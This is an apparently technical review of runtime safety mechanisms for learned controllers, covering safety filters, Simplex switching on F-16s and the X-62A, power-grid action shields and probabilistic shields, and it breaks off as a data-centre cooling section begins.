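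Their most striking example is a filter that limits the roll rate in an aircraft's roll and yaw control. The base controller alone has a phase margin of about 73 degrees, which falls to 2.88 degrees while the filter is active. The loop becomes unstable if the actuators apply the filter's correction about 1.8 per cent more strongly than intended. If they apply it more weakly than intended, the aircraft violates the barrier condition wherever the filter acts. The correction must therefore be between 100 and about 101.8 per cent of its intended strength, which is hard to achieve with real actuators.

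Despite the small phase margin, it would take a delay of about 1.09 seconds to destabilise this aircraft, because the oscillation would be very slow.

Mousavi and colleagues respond by redesigning the base controller with the filter in mind. For the aircraft, the redesigned loop stays stable until the correction is more than 16 times its intended strength. In a smaller example, a redesign raised the phase margin from 33.8 to 90.8 degrees but cut the tolerable delay from 1.50 to 1.18 seconds. Engineers who have verified a base controller on its own therefore need to check its stability again with the filter active.

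### States that the filter does not limit

A filter can satisfy its constraint while another part of the machine's state grows without limit. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) simulated a cart balancing a pole, with a filter that kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright. The filter's pushes built up the cart's momentum, and the cart drifted away.

In a linear example, the base controller brought all three state variables to rest, but a filter that kept the first variable from going negative made the third grow without bound. Choi and colleagues prove that for linear systems with a single command, designers can guarantee bounded behaviour only if the variables outside the barrier function are stable by themselves. Otherwise, the designer needs a different barrier function or another actuator. When the researchers gave the cart a motor at the base of the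 pole and added a stability condition to the optimisation, the pole stayed within 60 degrees and the cart stopped drifting. Their theory assumes unlimited commands, but real actuator limits could prevent the filter from meeting the stability condition.

Filters can also create new resting points, where the machine settles at the edge of the safe set instead of reaching its target. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives tests for such points and for unbounded motion, and a way to choose a base controller that avoids both. The results apply only to linear systems with a single linear constraint, so they don't cover a sliding car.

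ChassisOptNet's safety layer limits sideslip, yaw rate, tyre force and steering, but not the car's position on the road. Staying in lane depends entirely on the commands the network proposes. With the fixed filter, the car strayed more than 3 m from its path. Designers could add lane position to the barrier conditions, but they would have to show that the steering can satisfy the position, tyre and handling limits together.

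## The F-16: switching from an untrusted controller to a trusted one

The Simplex architecture hands control to a backup controller, whereas a safety filter edits the command. The US Air Force has had an automatic system of this kind on F-16s since 2014, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. More recently, the Air Force has let learned controllers fly a modified F-16, and researchers have simulated groups of F-16s in which even the backup controller is untrusted.

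### The switching rule

In a Simplex design, a decision module chooses between the untrusted controller and the backup. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the backup's recoverable region as the largest set of states that contains nothing unsafe and that the machine never leaves while the backup is in control. The untrusted controller may act for another step only if

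f(x, u) ∈ R

where x is the present state, u the proposed command, f the model that gives the next state and R the recoverable region. If wind or sensor error makes several next states possible, all of them must lie in R.

The backup can be simple enough to verify because it does not have to do the untrusted controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. For example, a backup that can only brake to a stop can protect a car that a neural network is driving across a city.

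Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 100 m/s and its backup controller pulls up at 5 g. The wings then provide about 50 m/s² of upward acceleration and gravity takes away 10, which leaves 40 m/s². The descent stops after 2.5 seconds, and the height lost is

100² / (2 · 40) = 125 m

If the backup takes effect half a second late, the aircraft sinks another 50 m, so it needs 175 m in total. That figure assumes the untrusted controller holds the descent steady during the delay. A faulty one might push the nose down and add 20 m/s² of downward acceleration, and the switching rule has to allow for that too.

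| Time before the backup takes effect | Height needed, steady descent | Height needed, controller pushes down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 125 m | 125 m |
| 0.1 s | 135 m | 140 m |
| 0.5 s | 175 m | 204 m |
| 1 s | 225 m | 290 m |

Checking more often therefore lets the untrusted controller fly lower. The F-15's first safeguard compared the aircraft's present state with fixed limits, so it tripped too late. The Simplex rule avoids that mistake by including the distance the recovery will take, but it depends on knowing what the backup can do. If a heavy load cuts the net acceleration to 30 m/s², the aircraft needs 167 m to recover, and if the backup takes over at 125 m, the aircraft hits the ground at 50 m/s.

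Phan and colleagues list three ways to make the check. The decision module can shrink the recoverable region by the greatest distance the machine could move in one step, and switch whenever the current state is outside the smaller region. It can simulate the proposed command for one step, which works if the model is deterministic. Or it can compute every state reachable in one step, which allows for uncertainty but takes longer. Jäger and colleagues describe a similar trade-off among published switching rules. Regions fixed in advance are quick to check but make the system switch too early, while proofs computed during operation allow more freedom but may not finish in time.

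### Auto GCAS: a backup for the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has no learned components. Its software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and flies the escape maneuver.

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. A system that pulled up whenever the ground was near would disrupt their manoeuvres, and they would want to switch it off. The designers therefore required the F-16's system to avoid nuisance activations, in which it takes control when the pilot was about to recover anyway. This is why it waits until the last moment.

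The requirement conflicts with the safety margin. Suppose pilots in the 100 m/s descent normally start to pull up at 200 m. A system that needs 175 m to recover can wait a quarter of a second longer than they do. If its designers add 50 m to cover errors in the map and the measured altitude, it takes over at 225 m, before a competent pilot would act.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit gave warnings and the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft, but the student could not respond. At about the time of the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

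The average rate of descent was more than 270 m/s. At that speed the simplified formula gives a height loss of over 900 m, or about 3,000 feet, and each half-second of delay adds another 135 m. The formula leaves out the time it takes to roll upright, so a real system has to start the recovery earlier. No warning, however early, would have helped here, which is the argument for letting the backup control the aircraft rather than only warn the pilot.

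The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave a newer count of at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and the count was part of an announcement about a sale to Israel. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

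These rescues are unusually good evidence for a runtime assurance system because they happened in ordinary service rather than in planned tests. But a count of rescues omits the occasions when the system acted needlessly or failed to act. The laboratory also states that flying into terrain accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, the system would prevent about 73 per cent of all F-16 fatalities, but the 98 per cent figure is an estimate of what the system can do, and the rescues alone cannot confirm it.

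### Learned controllers in the X-62A

Learned controllers have flown the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, under human supervision. Kohler (2024) gives the Air Force's account in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Over 21 test flights, the Test Pilot School and DARPA, the US defence research agency, changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The learned controllers flew dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, first defensively and later nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could independently disengage the learned controller, but never had to during the dogfights.

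The controllers learned from billions of simulated engagements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added structural limits before the flights. Even a controller that wins consistently may exceed a limit that was missing from its training.

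The magazine counts the 21 flights as a separate phase before the dogfights, and quotes DARPA's programme manager as saying that the pilots did not have to take control then either. But 21 flights is a small sample. If every flight had used the same software under similar conditions, 21 flights without an intervention would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that pilots would need to intervene on at most 13 per cent of flights. The software changed, so the flights do not establish even that limit for the final version.

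The flights show that a learned controller can fly a full-size fighter close to another aircraft, and that engineers can revise one quickly between flights. They provide little evidence about how well the supervision works. No pilot used the safety switch, so the flights did not test whether the aircraft would recover afterward. A pilot could also have very little time to use it. If the two aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, 2,000 feet left 1.1 seconds, and a pilot who needed a second to notice a fault and react would have used nearly all of it.

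The Air Force intended the tests to inform its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a programme of uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In April 2024 the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand of these jets in the following decade. Because they have nobody aboard, an automatic monitor and backup would have to do the safety pilot's job.

### Checking the backup's plan in flight

An automatic backup for a dogfight or a crowded sky would be complicated. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers can calculate a backup and a switching rule directly for linear machines with linear limits, but have no direct method for nonlinear ones. In the paper's design, the decision module checks each plan the backup produces, so nobody has to verify the backup in advance.

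At every step, the untrusted controller proposes one command. The backup controller then computes a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and continues with an escape. The decision module simulates this sequence and accepts it only if the machine stays safe throughout and can stay safe forever by repeating the last command. If the module accepts the sequence, it carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the sequence it has already stored.

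In the example of the sinking aircraft, the untrusted controller might propose another half-second of descent from 200 m. The backup adds a pull-up, the simulation shows the aircraft levelling out at 25 m, and the module accepts the plan. At the next step, the aircraft is at 150 m and the controller proposes to keep descending. That would take it to 100 m, which is too low for any pull-up to succeed, so the module rejects the new plan and flies the stored pull-up, which still works because it starts at 150 m.

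The safety proof shows that a machine that starts with a safe plan always has one, whatever the two controllers do. It uses the same reasoning as recursive feasibility in predictive safety filters. The proof would also hold for a module that rejected every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem. They prove that the untrusted controller stays in control at every step if it never proposes a command that rules out escape, the backup always finds an escape when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

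They tested the design on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards the opposite side at 807 feet per second. Flying straight across would have caused a collision in the centre. The backup used neural networks compressed from a drone collision-avoidance system built mainly for encounters between two aircraft. Where the table lists the networks alone, they issue turn instructions as they normally would, while Black-Box Simplex uses them only to generate escape plans. Black-Box Simplex had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, three times the usual threshold for a near collision.

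| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks alone and Black-Box Simplex both kept four aircraft safe, but the networks alone sent them on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex kept them closer to their straight routes because it intervened only when the escape was about to become unavailable. With 15 aircraft, the flight paths resembled a roundabout, although nobody had programmed that pattern.

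The module accepted a plan only if it ended with every aircraft banked by less than 15 degrees and all the distances between them growing for several seconds. If two aircraft are moving apart and fly straight at constant speed, they never come closer again, so the module did not have to simulate beyond that point.

The half-foot margin in the 15-aircraft case is meaningful only in a simulation that matches the module's model exactly, because a gust or a small position error would use it up. Mehmood and colleagues did allow for uncertainty in a simpler study of seven robots, where the module used reachability analysis to compute all the positions that sensor errors or disturbances could lead to. This took about 2 milliseconds, but the robots had linear dynamics and 28 state variables in total, while the 15 aircraft had nonlinear dynamics and 240 state variables. The paper describes reachability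 analysis as currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

Uncertainty also builds up over a stored plan, because the plan does not react to new events. In the robot study, each plan had 12 steps of 0.3 seconds, so an error of 0.1 units per second in a robot's speed puts its position off by 0.36 units by the end. For two robots approaching each other, the module has to allow for twice that error, or 0.72 units, when the required separation is 1.7 units.

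Computing time is another limit. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the module made a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could cover only about 7 seconds of flight between decisions, while crossing the 90,000-foot circle takes almost two minutes. Fifteen processors working in parallel could simulate about 110 seconds. If the check is too slow, the aircraft follow the stored plan, so the safety guarantee still holds, but the untrusted controller would seldom fly them.

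Black-Box Simplex removes the need to trust the backup controller. Engineers must still trust the model, the sensors and the decision module, and they need a safe plan to start with. For the F-16s, that plan was to fly in clockwise circles indefinitely. Computer-checked proofs can cover the switching logic, but not whether the model matches the aircraft.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, an untrusted controller that triggered a switch stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. That is reasonable after a serious fault but excessive after one bad command, because a backup built only for safety may never finish the task. Black-Box Simplex returns control as soon as a new plan passes the check. If the machine is still close to the boundary, control may pass back and forth between the two controllers many times.

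Phan and colleagues use a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for taking it away, so that the backup doesn't have to take over again immediately. They simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, at which it needs 0.2 m to brake. The rover must stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, with another 1 cm allowed for gaps between its sensors. When the rover is moving at full speed, the backup therefore takes over if the next step would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The network gets control back only at 0.81 m. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five steps at full speed.

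Under this return rule, a backup that only braked would leave the rover beside the obstacle forever. Phan and colleagues' backup therefore stops, turns to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives until there is enough room.

Their other return rule simulates the network's commands for several steps and returns control to the network if none of them would trigger a switch. Neither rule can make the rover unsafe, as long as the original switching check continues to run at every step. However, frequent switching can cause instability, even between two controllers that are each stable alone. Jäger and colleagues describe the usual remedies, which are to prove that an energy-like quantity falls at each switch or to require a minimum time between switches so that disturbances can die away.

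More recent designs certify the return itself. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies a robot's recovery mode by showing that different paths under that mode converge at a known rate. The untrusted behaviour can then run unfiltered as long as a certified switch remains possible. But a proof that the recovery mode works does not show that leaving it is safe. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) covers switching in both directions. Its method divides the possible states into boxes and finds those from which the recovery controller is guaranteed to reach, within a fixed number of steps, a region where the learned controller can resume. It excludes any box for which it cannot determine this, and issues no certificate if no suitable boxes remain.

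### Learning from the mistake

If the network hasn't changed when it regains control, it could repeat its mistake. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain it while the backup is in control. The network still proposes a command at each step. The software simulates what that command would have done and scores the result, with a large penalty if the machine would have left the recoverable region. This lets the network learn from bad commands without the machine carrying them out.

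On a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared that penalty with the more obvious method of replacing each bad command with the backup's and training on the replacement. They used two learning algorithms with each method and tested every network from 1,000 starting points. Networks trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with the penalty never did. A network trained only on corrected commands cannot learn that its own proposals were wrong, so the safety record of an override layer trained behind a filter may not show that the layer itself is safe.

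The rover ran from 10,000 random starting points, and the backup took over in 456 of those runs. The backup controlled the rover for 70,974 steps in total, and the network trained on each of them. Phan and colleagues then tested the original and retrained networks without a backup, from the same 1,000 starting points.

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Original network | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
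| Backup would have been needed | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on the places where the network was failing. But the obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the figures do not show how the rover would do elsewhere. The network also still failed in eight of 1,000 runs, which is far too many for it to drive without its backup.

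A second study used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to control a diabetic patient's blood glucose. Too much insulin is dangerous, and the device cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the backup turns off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

The recoverable region in that study protected the patient only from low glucose. With the pump off, glucose can rise above the safe range without violating the switching rule. The backup protects only against the hazards its designers accounted for when they defined the region, so an insulin pump needs a return rule for medical reasons as well as for performance.

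### A deadline for recovery

Some learned controllers have to look unsafe for a moment before they can recover. For example, if a fault reverses one of a spacecraft's actuators, a command to turn left turns it right. An adaptive controller can detect the reversal only after the spacecraft responds the wrong way. A strict monitor would detect the growing error, switch to a safe holding mode and stay there, just as the controller was identifying the fault.

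Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, found this problem in simulation. The adaptive controller recovered from 97.8 per cent of reversed-actuator faults, while a conventional controller that took no account of faults recovered from none. But a shield that latched into its holding mode could suppress even the adaptive controller. Shojaei therefore sets a recovery deadline. The monitor lets the controller continue through the transient and engages the holding mode if the controller has not recovered by the deadline.

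The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method. In its basic form, an engineer runs a set of trials not used in training and records how long each recovery takes. With 99 trials, the 95th shortest time is a deadline that a new recovery will meet with at least 95 per cent probability, provided that the new fault comes from the same mix as the trials. This holds for any distribution of recovery times. With the deadline in place, the controller remained 94.5 per cent autonomous, and the shield still caught the cases that did not recover.

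The condition about the mix of faults matters because a deadline set from milder faults carries no guarantee for faults beyond the range used in training. A retrained version of the controller recovered from those faults only 57 to 67 per cent of the time.

A deadline limits how long the monitor waits for the learned controller, but unlike the Simplex rule, it does not by itself establish that the backup could still save the machine when the time runs out. A spacecraft turning slowly in empty space may still be recoverable after the wait. The aircraft sinking at 100 m/s would lose at least 100 m in a one-second wait, so its monitor could allow the wait only if the aircraft were high enough for the backup to pull up afterward.

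## Power grids: shields that remove unsafe actions

A safety filter can change a steering angle slightly, but a power line is either connected or disconnected, so a grid controller often has to choose from a list of separate actions. A shield removes the actions that could lead to a violation and lets the learned controller choose among the rest. Gitesh Malik's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (April 2026) reports simulation tests of a shielded controller for transmission grids. Its shield looks one step ahead. Other shields look indefinitely far ahead, but they need a complete model of the system.

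### The operator's problem

Current heats a power line, so every line has a thermal limit. A line's loading is the flow it carries as a share of that limit. When a line disconnects, its power moves to the remaining lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single component, a rule known as N-1 security.

An operator can relieve an overloaded line by paying power stations to change their output, or by switching lines and substation connections to reroute power. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, point out that switching is cheap because it uses circuit breakers the grid already has. But switching is difficult because there are so many options. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, calculate that a substation joining four lines, two generators and one load offers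 55 switching actions. On larger grids, a single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations.

Researchers usually test grid controllers in Grid2Op, a simulator built by RTE, the French transmission operator. In Marchesini and colleagues' version, each step represents five minutes, and a line that stays overloaded for more than two steps disconnects. The run ends if the grid fails to meet demand or splits into separate parts.

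Marchesini and colleagues also tested a fixed trigger that makes the learned controller do nothing while every line is below 95 per cent of its limit, so doing nothing serves as the base controller. On a grid with 14 substations, the trigger raised one learned controller's average survival from 74 to 99 per cent of a month. On grids with 36 or 118 substations, no controller in the same comparison averaged more than 29 per cent.

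### A shield that simulates one step

Malik's learned network reads the line loadings, generator outputs, demand and switch positions, then proposes an action. The paper's implementation notes list only two kinds of action, doing nothing and disconnecting one line, so a grid with 20 lines has 21 possible actions. Malik calls the design hierarchical because one layer proposes an action and a lower layer decides whether the grid can carry it out.

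The shield simulates the proposed action for one step and accepts it if

highest line loading in f(s, a) ≤ 0.98

where s is the present state of the grid, a the proposed action and f the simulator. Suppose three identical lines run side by side, each at 60 per cent of its limit. Disconnecting one puts the other two at 90 per cent, so the shield accepts. Disconnecting a second would put the last line at 180 per cent, so the shield refuses.

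The paper gives two accounts of what happens after the shield rejects an action. In the main text, the shield searches a short list for the safe action that changes the fewest controls, but in the implementation notes it does nothing. Doing nothing can also be unsafe. If a storm has just brought down a line and neighbouring lines are at 105 per cent of capacity, they will stay overloaded until something changes.

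Malik trained the controllers on a 14-substation grid and tested them there for up to 200 steps, first in normal conditions and then with a forced line outage.

| Conditions | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Learned, no shield | 164 | 92% | none |
| Normal | Learned, with shield | 188 | 89% | not reported |
| Normal | Random, with shield | 102 | 96% | not reported |
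| Line outage | Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% | none |
| Line outage | Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

After an outage, the shield tripled the ordinary learned controller's survival time, but it did not enforce the thermal limit, since average peak loading was still 114 per cent. This contradicts Malik's description of safety as an invariant that holds regardless of the learned controller. The random controller with a shield lasted only about half of the 200 steps, so approving actions one at a time was not enough to keep the grid running.

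The hierarchical controller did best, but its shield intervened only once in every four runs, so nearly all of its advantage must have come from better proposals. Malik reports no stress test of this controller without its shield, which would have measured the shield's contribution directly.

The tests also don't include a controller that never acts, although doing nothing is the shield's fallback. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, found that such a controller survived 847 steps on average on a 14-substation grid. Their runs lasted up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days, while Malik's stopped after less than 17 hours. Zetto and colleagues' best controller, which searches through sequences of future actions, averaged 7,937 steps.

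### Moving to a larger grid

Malik then used the hierarchical controller on grids it had not been trained on. On one, it survived 190 steps on average, with a peak loading of 84 per cent. The table shows a comparison on a larger grid from a 2021 competition.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 200 | 88% | none |
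| Shield only | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Hierarchical, no shield | 200 | 98% | none |
| Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

The shield lowered the hierarchical controller's peak loading by 11 percentage points, but the ordinary learned controller did almost as well with neither a hierarchy nor a shield. These results do not support Malik's conclusion that combining the two is essential.

Surviving 200 steps, about 2.5 per cent of a month, is also a weak test. Eight of the nine switching controllers that Marchesini and colleagues tested on a 36-substation grid lasted longer, yet the team still judged such controllers far from able to run a complex grid for long. Malik's grid may be the same size as theirs, since both have 59 lines. Malik also reports 118 buses, or connection points, but 59 lines are too few to connect that many.

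### Computing a shield in advance

A formal shield prevents later violations as well as immediate ones. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state as one from which some strategy can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions certain to lead to another safe state.

This simplified grid has the same three parallel lines as before. A storm lasts one step and can bring down one line. The controller can wait or switch one line, and a reconnected line returns at the end of the step. The table shows everything that might happen next.

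| Present state | Loading of each line | If the controller waits | If it switches a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, three lines | 60% | Calm or storm, three lines | Disconnects: calm or storm, two lines |
| Storm, three lines | 60% | Calm, three or two lines | Disconnects: calm with two lines, or overload |
| Calm, two lines | 90% | Calm or storm, two lines | Reconnects: calm or storm, three lines |
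| Storm, two lines | 90% | Calm with two lines, or overload | Reconnects: calm with three lines, or overload |
| Overload | 180% | Violation | Violation |

The calculation starts with the four states that are not overloaded. It then removes any state in which every action might lead outside the set. It removes "Storm, two lines" because the storm could bring down another line whether the controller waits or reconnects. It then repeats the check on the three remaining states. Each has an action that is certain to keep the grid within those three, so the calculation stops.

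The finished shield permits waiting when all three lines are connected and reconnecting when only two are. It forbids disconnecting a line even in calm weather, because a storm might arrive before the controller could reconnect it.

Malik's test would allow that disconnection, since two lines at 90 per cent are within the limit. It would then allow the controller to wait with two lines until a storm arrived, when neither action would be safe. Replacing a refused action with "do nothing" increases the danger in this example, because the formal shield forbids waiting with two lines.

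The formal shield guarantees that a grid starting in a safe state will never overload, whatever the learned controller proposes, as long as the model includes everything that can happen. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) adds that this shield never interferes with a controller that would have been safe anyway. Malik's shield guarantees only that an accepted action causes no overload in the next step, if the simulation is right. Malik suggests looking several steps ahead to catch overloads that develop slowly.

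*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes placing a shield either before or after the learned controller. A shield placed before the controller gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after it, as in Malik's design, replaces any unsafe action the controller proposes.

### When some risk is unavoidable

If a storm could bring down all three lines at once, no state in the example would be safe and the formal shield could not help. Even a one-in-a-billion chance would have this effect, because the calculation ignores probabilities. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore proposed shields that take probabilities into account.

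In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe software that computes such shields. It calculates the risk of each action in each state, which is the probability that a violation eventually occurs if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits every action whose risk is within a threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones.

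Suppose a storm follows 5 per cent of calm steps, and each storm has a 10 per cent chance of bringing down a line. Waiting in calm weather with two lines then has a risk of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 per cent, so a shield with a threshold of 1 per cent permits it. But the controller may wait again at the next step, and the next. Over 200 such waits, the probability of an overload is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

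Each action passes because its risk calculation assumes that the controller will behave safely afterwards. A controller that keeps waiting never does.

Heck and colleagues show the same failure in a simulated device that serves requests on battery power. The total risk was supposed to stay below 1 per cent. A shield that limited only the risk added by each action left the total risk at 47.9 per cent, the same as with no shield.

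They also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and avoid interfering with every controller that already meets the limit. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit the north or the south of a grid, and the total risk of failure must not exceed 50 per cent. In either region, the controller can protect the grid or take an unsafe action that is certain to cause a failure. A controller that takes the unsafe action in only one region meets the limit, whichever region it is. A shield that never interferes with such controllers must therefore allow the unsafe action in both regions, so it also allows a controller that always fails.

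Suppose the storm hits the north and the controller proposes to gamble. The shield cannot observe what the controller would have done in the south. Blocking the gamble may interfere with an acceptable controller, but allowing gambles in both regions may let through the controller that always fails.

Heck and colleagues therefore accept a more restrictive shield to keep risk within the limit. Their method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then considers choices from recorded runs one at a time. It adds a choice only if the worst controller the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. With the battery-powered device, this kept the risk at 1 per cent and allowed 79 per cent of the controller's choices, barely more than the 77 per cent that a zero-risk shield allowed. In a slippery corridor with a pit, where the limit was 10 per cent, it allowed 20 per cent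 of choices instead of 2.

The shield can also grow after deployment, but only between runs. Heck and colleagues prove that updating it during a run can let the total risk exceed the limit, even when each version of the shield is safe by itself.

### A budget for risk

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the controller a risk budget for the whole run. With each action, the controller must assign a budget to each possible next state. Each of these budgets must be at least the risk that the controller cannot avoid from that state, and their probability-weighted average must not exceed the current budget.

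Suppose the grid has two lines connected, the weather is calm and the budget is 1 per cent. If the controller waits, the storm state needs a budget of 10 per cent, because that is the lowest risk available there. It occurs 5 per cent of the time, so it uses 0.5 percentage points of the average. The calm state can have the rest:

(1 − 0.5) / 0.95 ≈ 0.53 per cent

That is enough for a second wait, which leaves about 0.03 per cent. A third wait would need 0.5 per cent, so the controller must reconnect the line. A 1 per cent threshold on each action would have let it wait indefinitely.

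### Probabilities that nobody knows exactly

The budget is reliable only if the estimated probabilities are accurate. Suppose engineers have records of 100 storms, 10 of which brought down a line. The best estimate of the probability is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4.9 to 17.6 per cent. At the upper end, one wait carries a risk of about 0.88 per cent, and the budget no longer allows a second.

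Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute the shield using the worst-case probabilities within such intervals. The limit on total risk holds if every interval contains its true value, and they set the intervals so that this should be the case with 95 per cent confidence.

The method matters most for rare events. If none of the 100 storms had brought down a line, a shield that used the best estimate would treat the risk as zero and permit unlimited waiting. The interval would still include risks of up to 3.6 per cent. More data can narrow the interval, but no number of storms without a failure can prove that failure is impossible.

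Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in three simulated settings, including versions of Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. Shields built from best estimates often broke the safety limit when data were limited. The cautious shields met the limit but earned lower rewards with little data, and in one setting the smallest samples were too small to build one. A grid operator could not collect thousands of samples of every dangerous situation on a working grid, so most samples would have to come from a simulator. The confidence intervals would then account for random variation in the simulator, but not for errors in its model of the grid.

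Reusing data can also weaken a guarantee. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate safe states and permitted actions from recorded behaviour when the system's dynamics are unknown. Their confidence statement applies to a set of states chosen beforehand. If engineers use the same data to search for the set, they need a separate argument to certify it.

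### Too many states

A five-state table is easy to check, but a real grid has far too many states to list. Each line can be on or off, so the 20 lines of the 14-substation grid have about a million combinations, and a grid with 59 lines has about 6 × 10¹⁷. Demand, generation and substation connections multiply these numbers. The largest model in Heck and colleagues' tests had about 87,000 states.

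Engineers can build a smaller model that keeps only what matters for safety, as in the storm example, which ignores individual customers. Pranger and Könighofer say building such a model takes considerable effort and expertise. The shield also needs a program that converts each real observation into a state of the small model. If that program reports calm weather during a storm, the shield will apply the wrong row of its table.

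Simulating ahead removes the need for the list, because the software examines only states the grid can reach from its present one. This is the main argument for Malik's approach. But looking further ahead soon takes a lot of computation. With 21 actions, there are 9,261 sequences of three steps and more than four million of five, before allowing for changes in weather and demand. Zetto and colleagues' standard version runs at most 250 simulations per decision, so it explores promising sequences and leaves out most of the others.

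A partial search can still improve safety if it finds one sequence of actions that keeps the grid running. The shield can store that sequence as an escape plan, as Black-Box Simplex does for aircraft. The plan protects the grid only against the disturbances included in the simulation. To preserve N-1 security, the shield would have to repeat the check with each line and generator out of service in turn.

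### Errors in the model

Every kind of shield inherits the errors of its model, and Malik's threshold of 98 per cent leaves little room for them. If the simulation underestimates a line's loading by 5 per cent, the shield can approve an action that puts the line at 103 per cent. A threshold of 90 per cent would cover an error of that size, but the shield would then reject the two-line arrangement whenever demand rose slightly.

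Malik's tests could show little about such errors because the shield predicted outcomes using the same simulator that stood in for the grid. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute model. A more informative test would give the shield incorrect line limits or demand forecasts and measure how often it approved an action that caused an overload.

The simulator omits some hazards. Marchesini and colleagues note that Grid2Op uses realistic but synthetic data, and that its random line failures do not amount to a full N-1 check. Han and colleagues distinguish the steady flows before and after a switch from the transient in between, when the grid may become unstable. A shield that compares only steady line loadings at five-minute intervals could approve a switch that destabilises the grid within seconds.

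## Data-centre cooling: learned control with an ordinary controller in reserve

Heat builds up in a data centre more slowly than instability spreads through a power grid, so a controller that acts every five minutes can often keep up. In August 2018, Google and its sister company DeepMind announced that learned software was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres, with a conventional rule-based controller ready to take over.

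Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Fans blow the hot air across coils carrying cold water. Chillers (large refrigeration machines) and cooling towers then cool the water again. The controller sets how many machines run and gives each a setpoint, a target such as a water temperature. The machine's own feedback loop then adjusts the machine to reach that target.

### From advice to direct control

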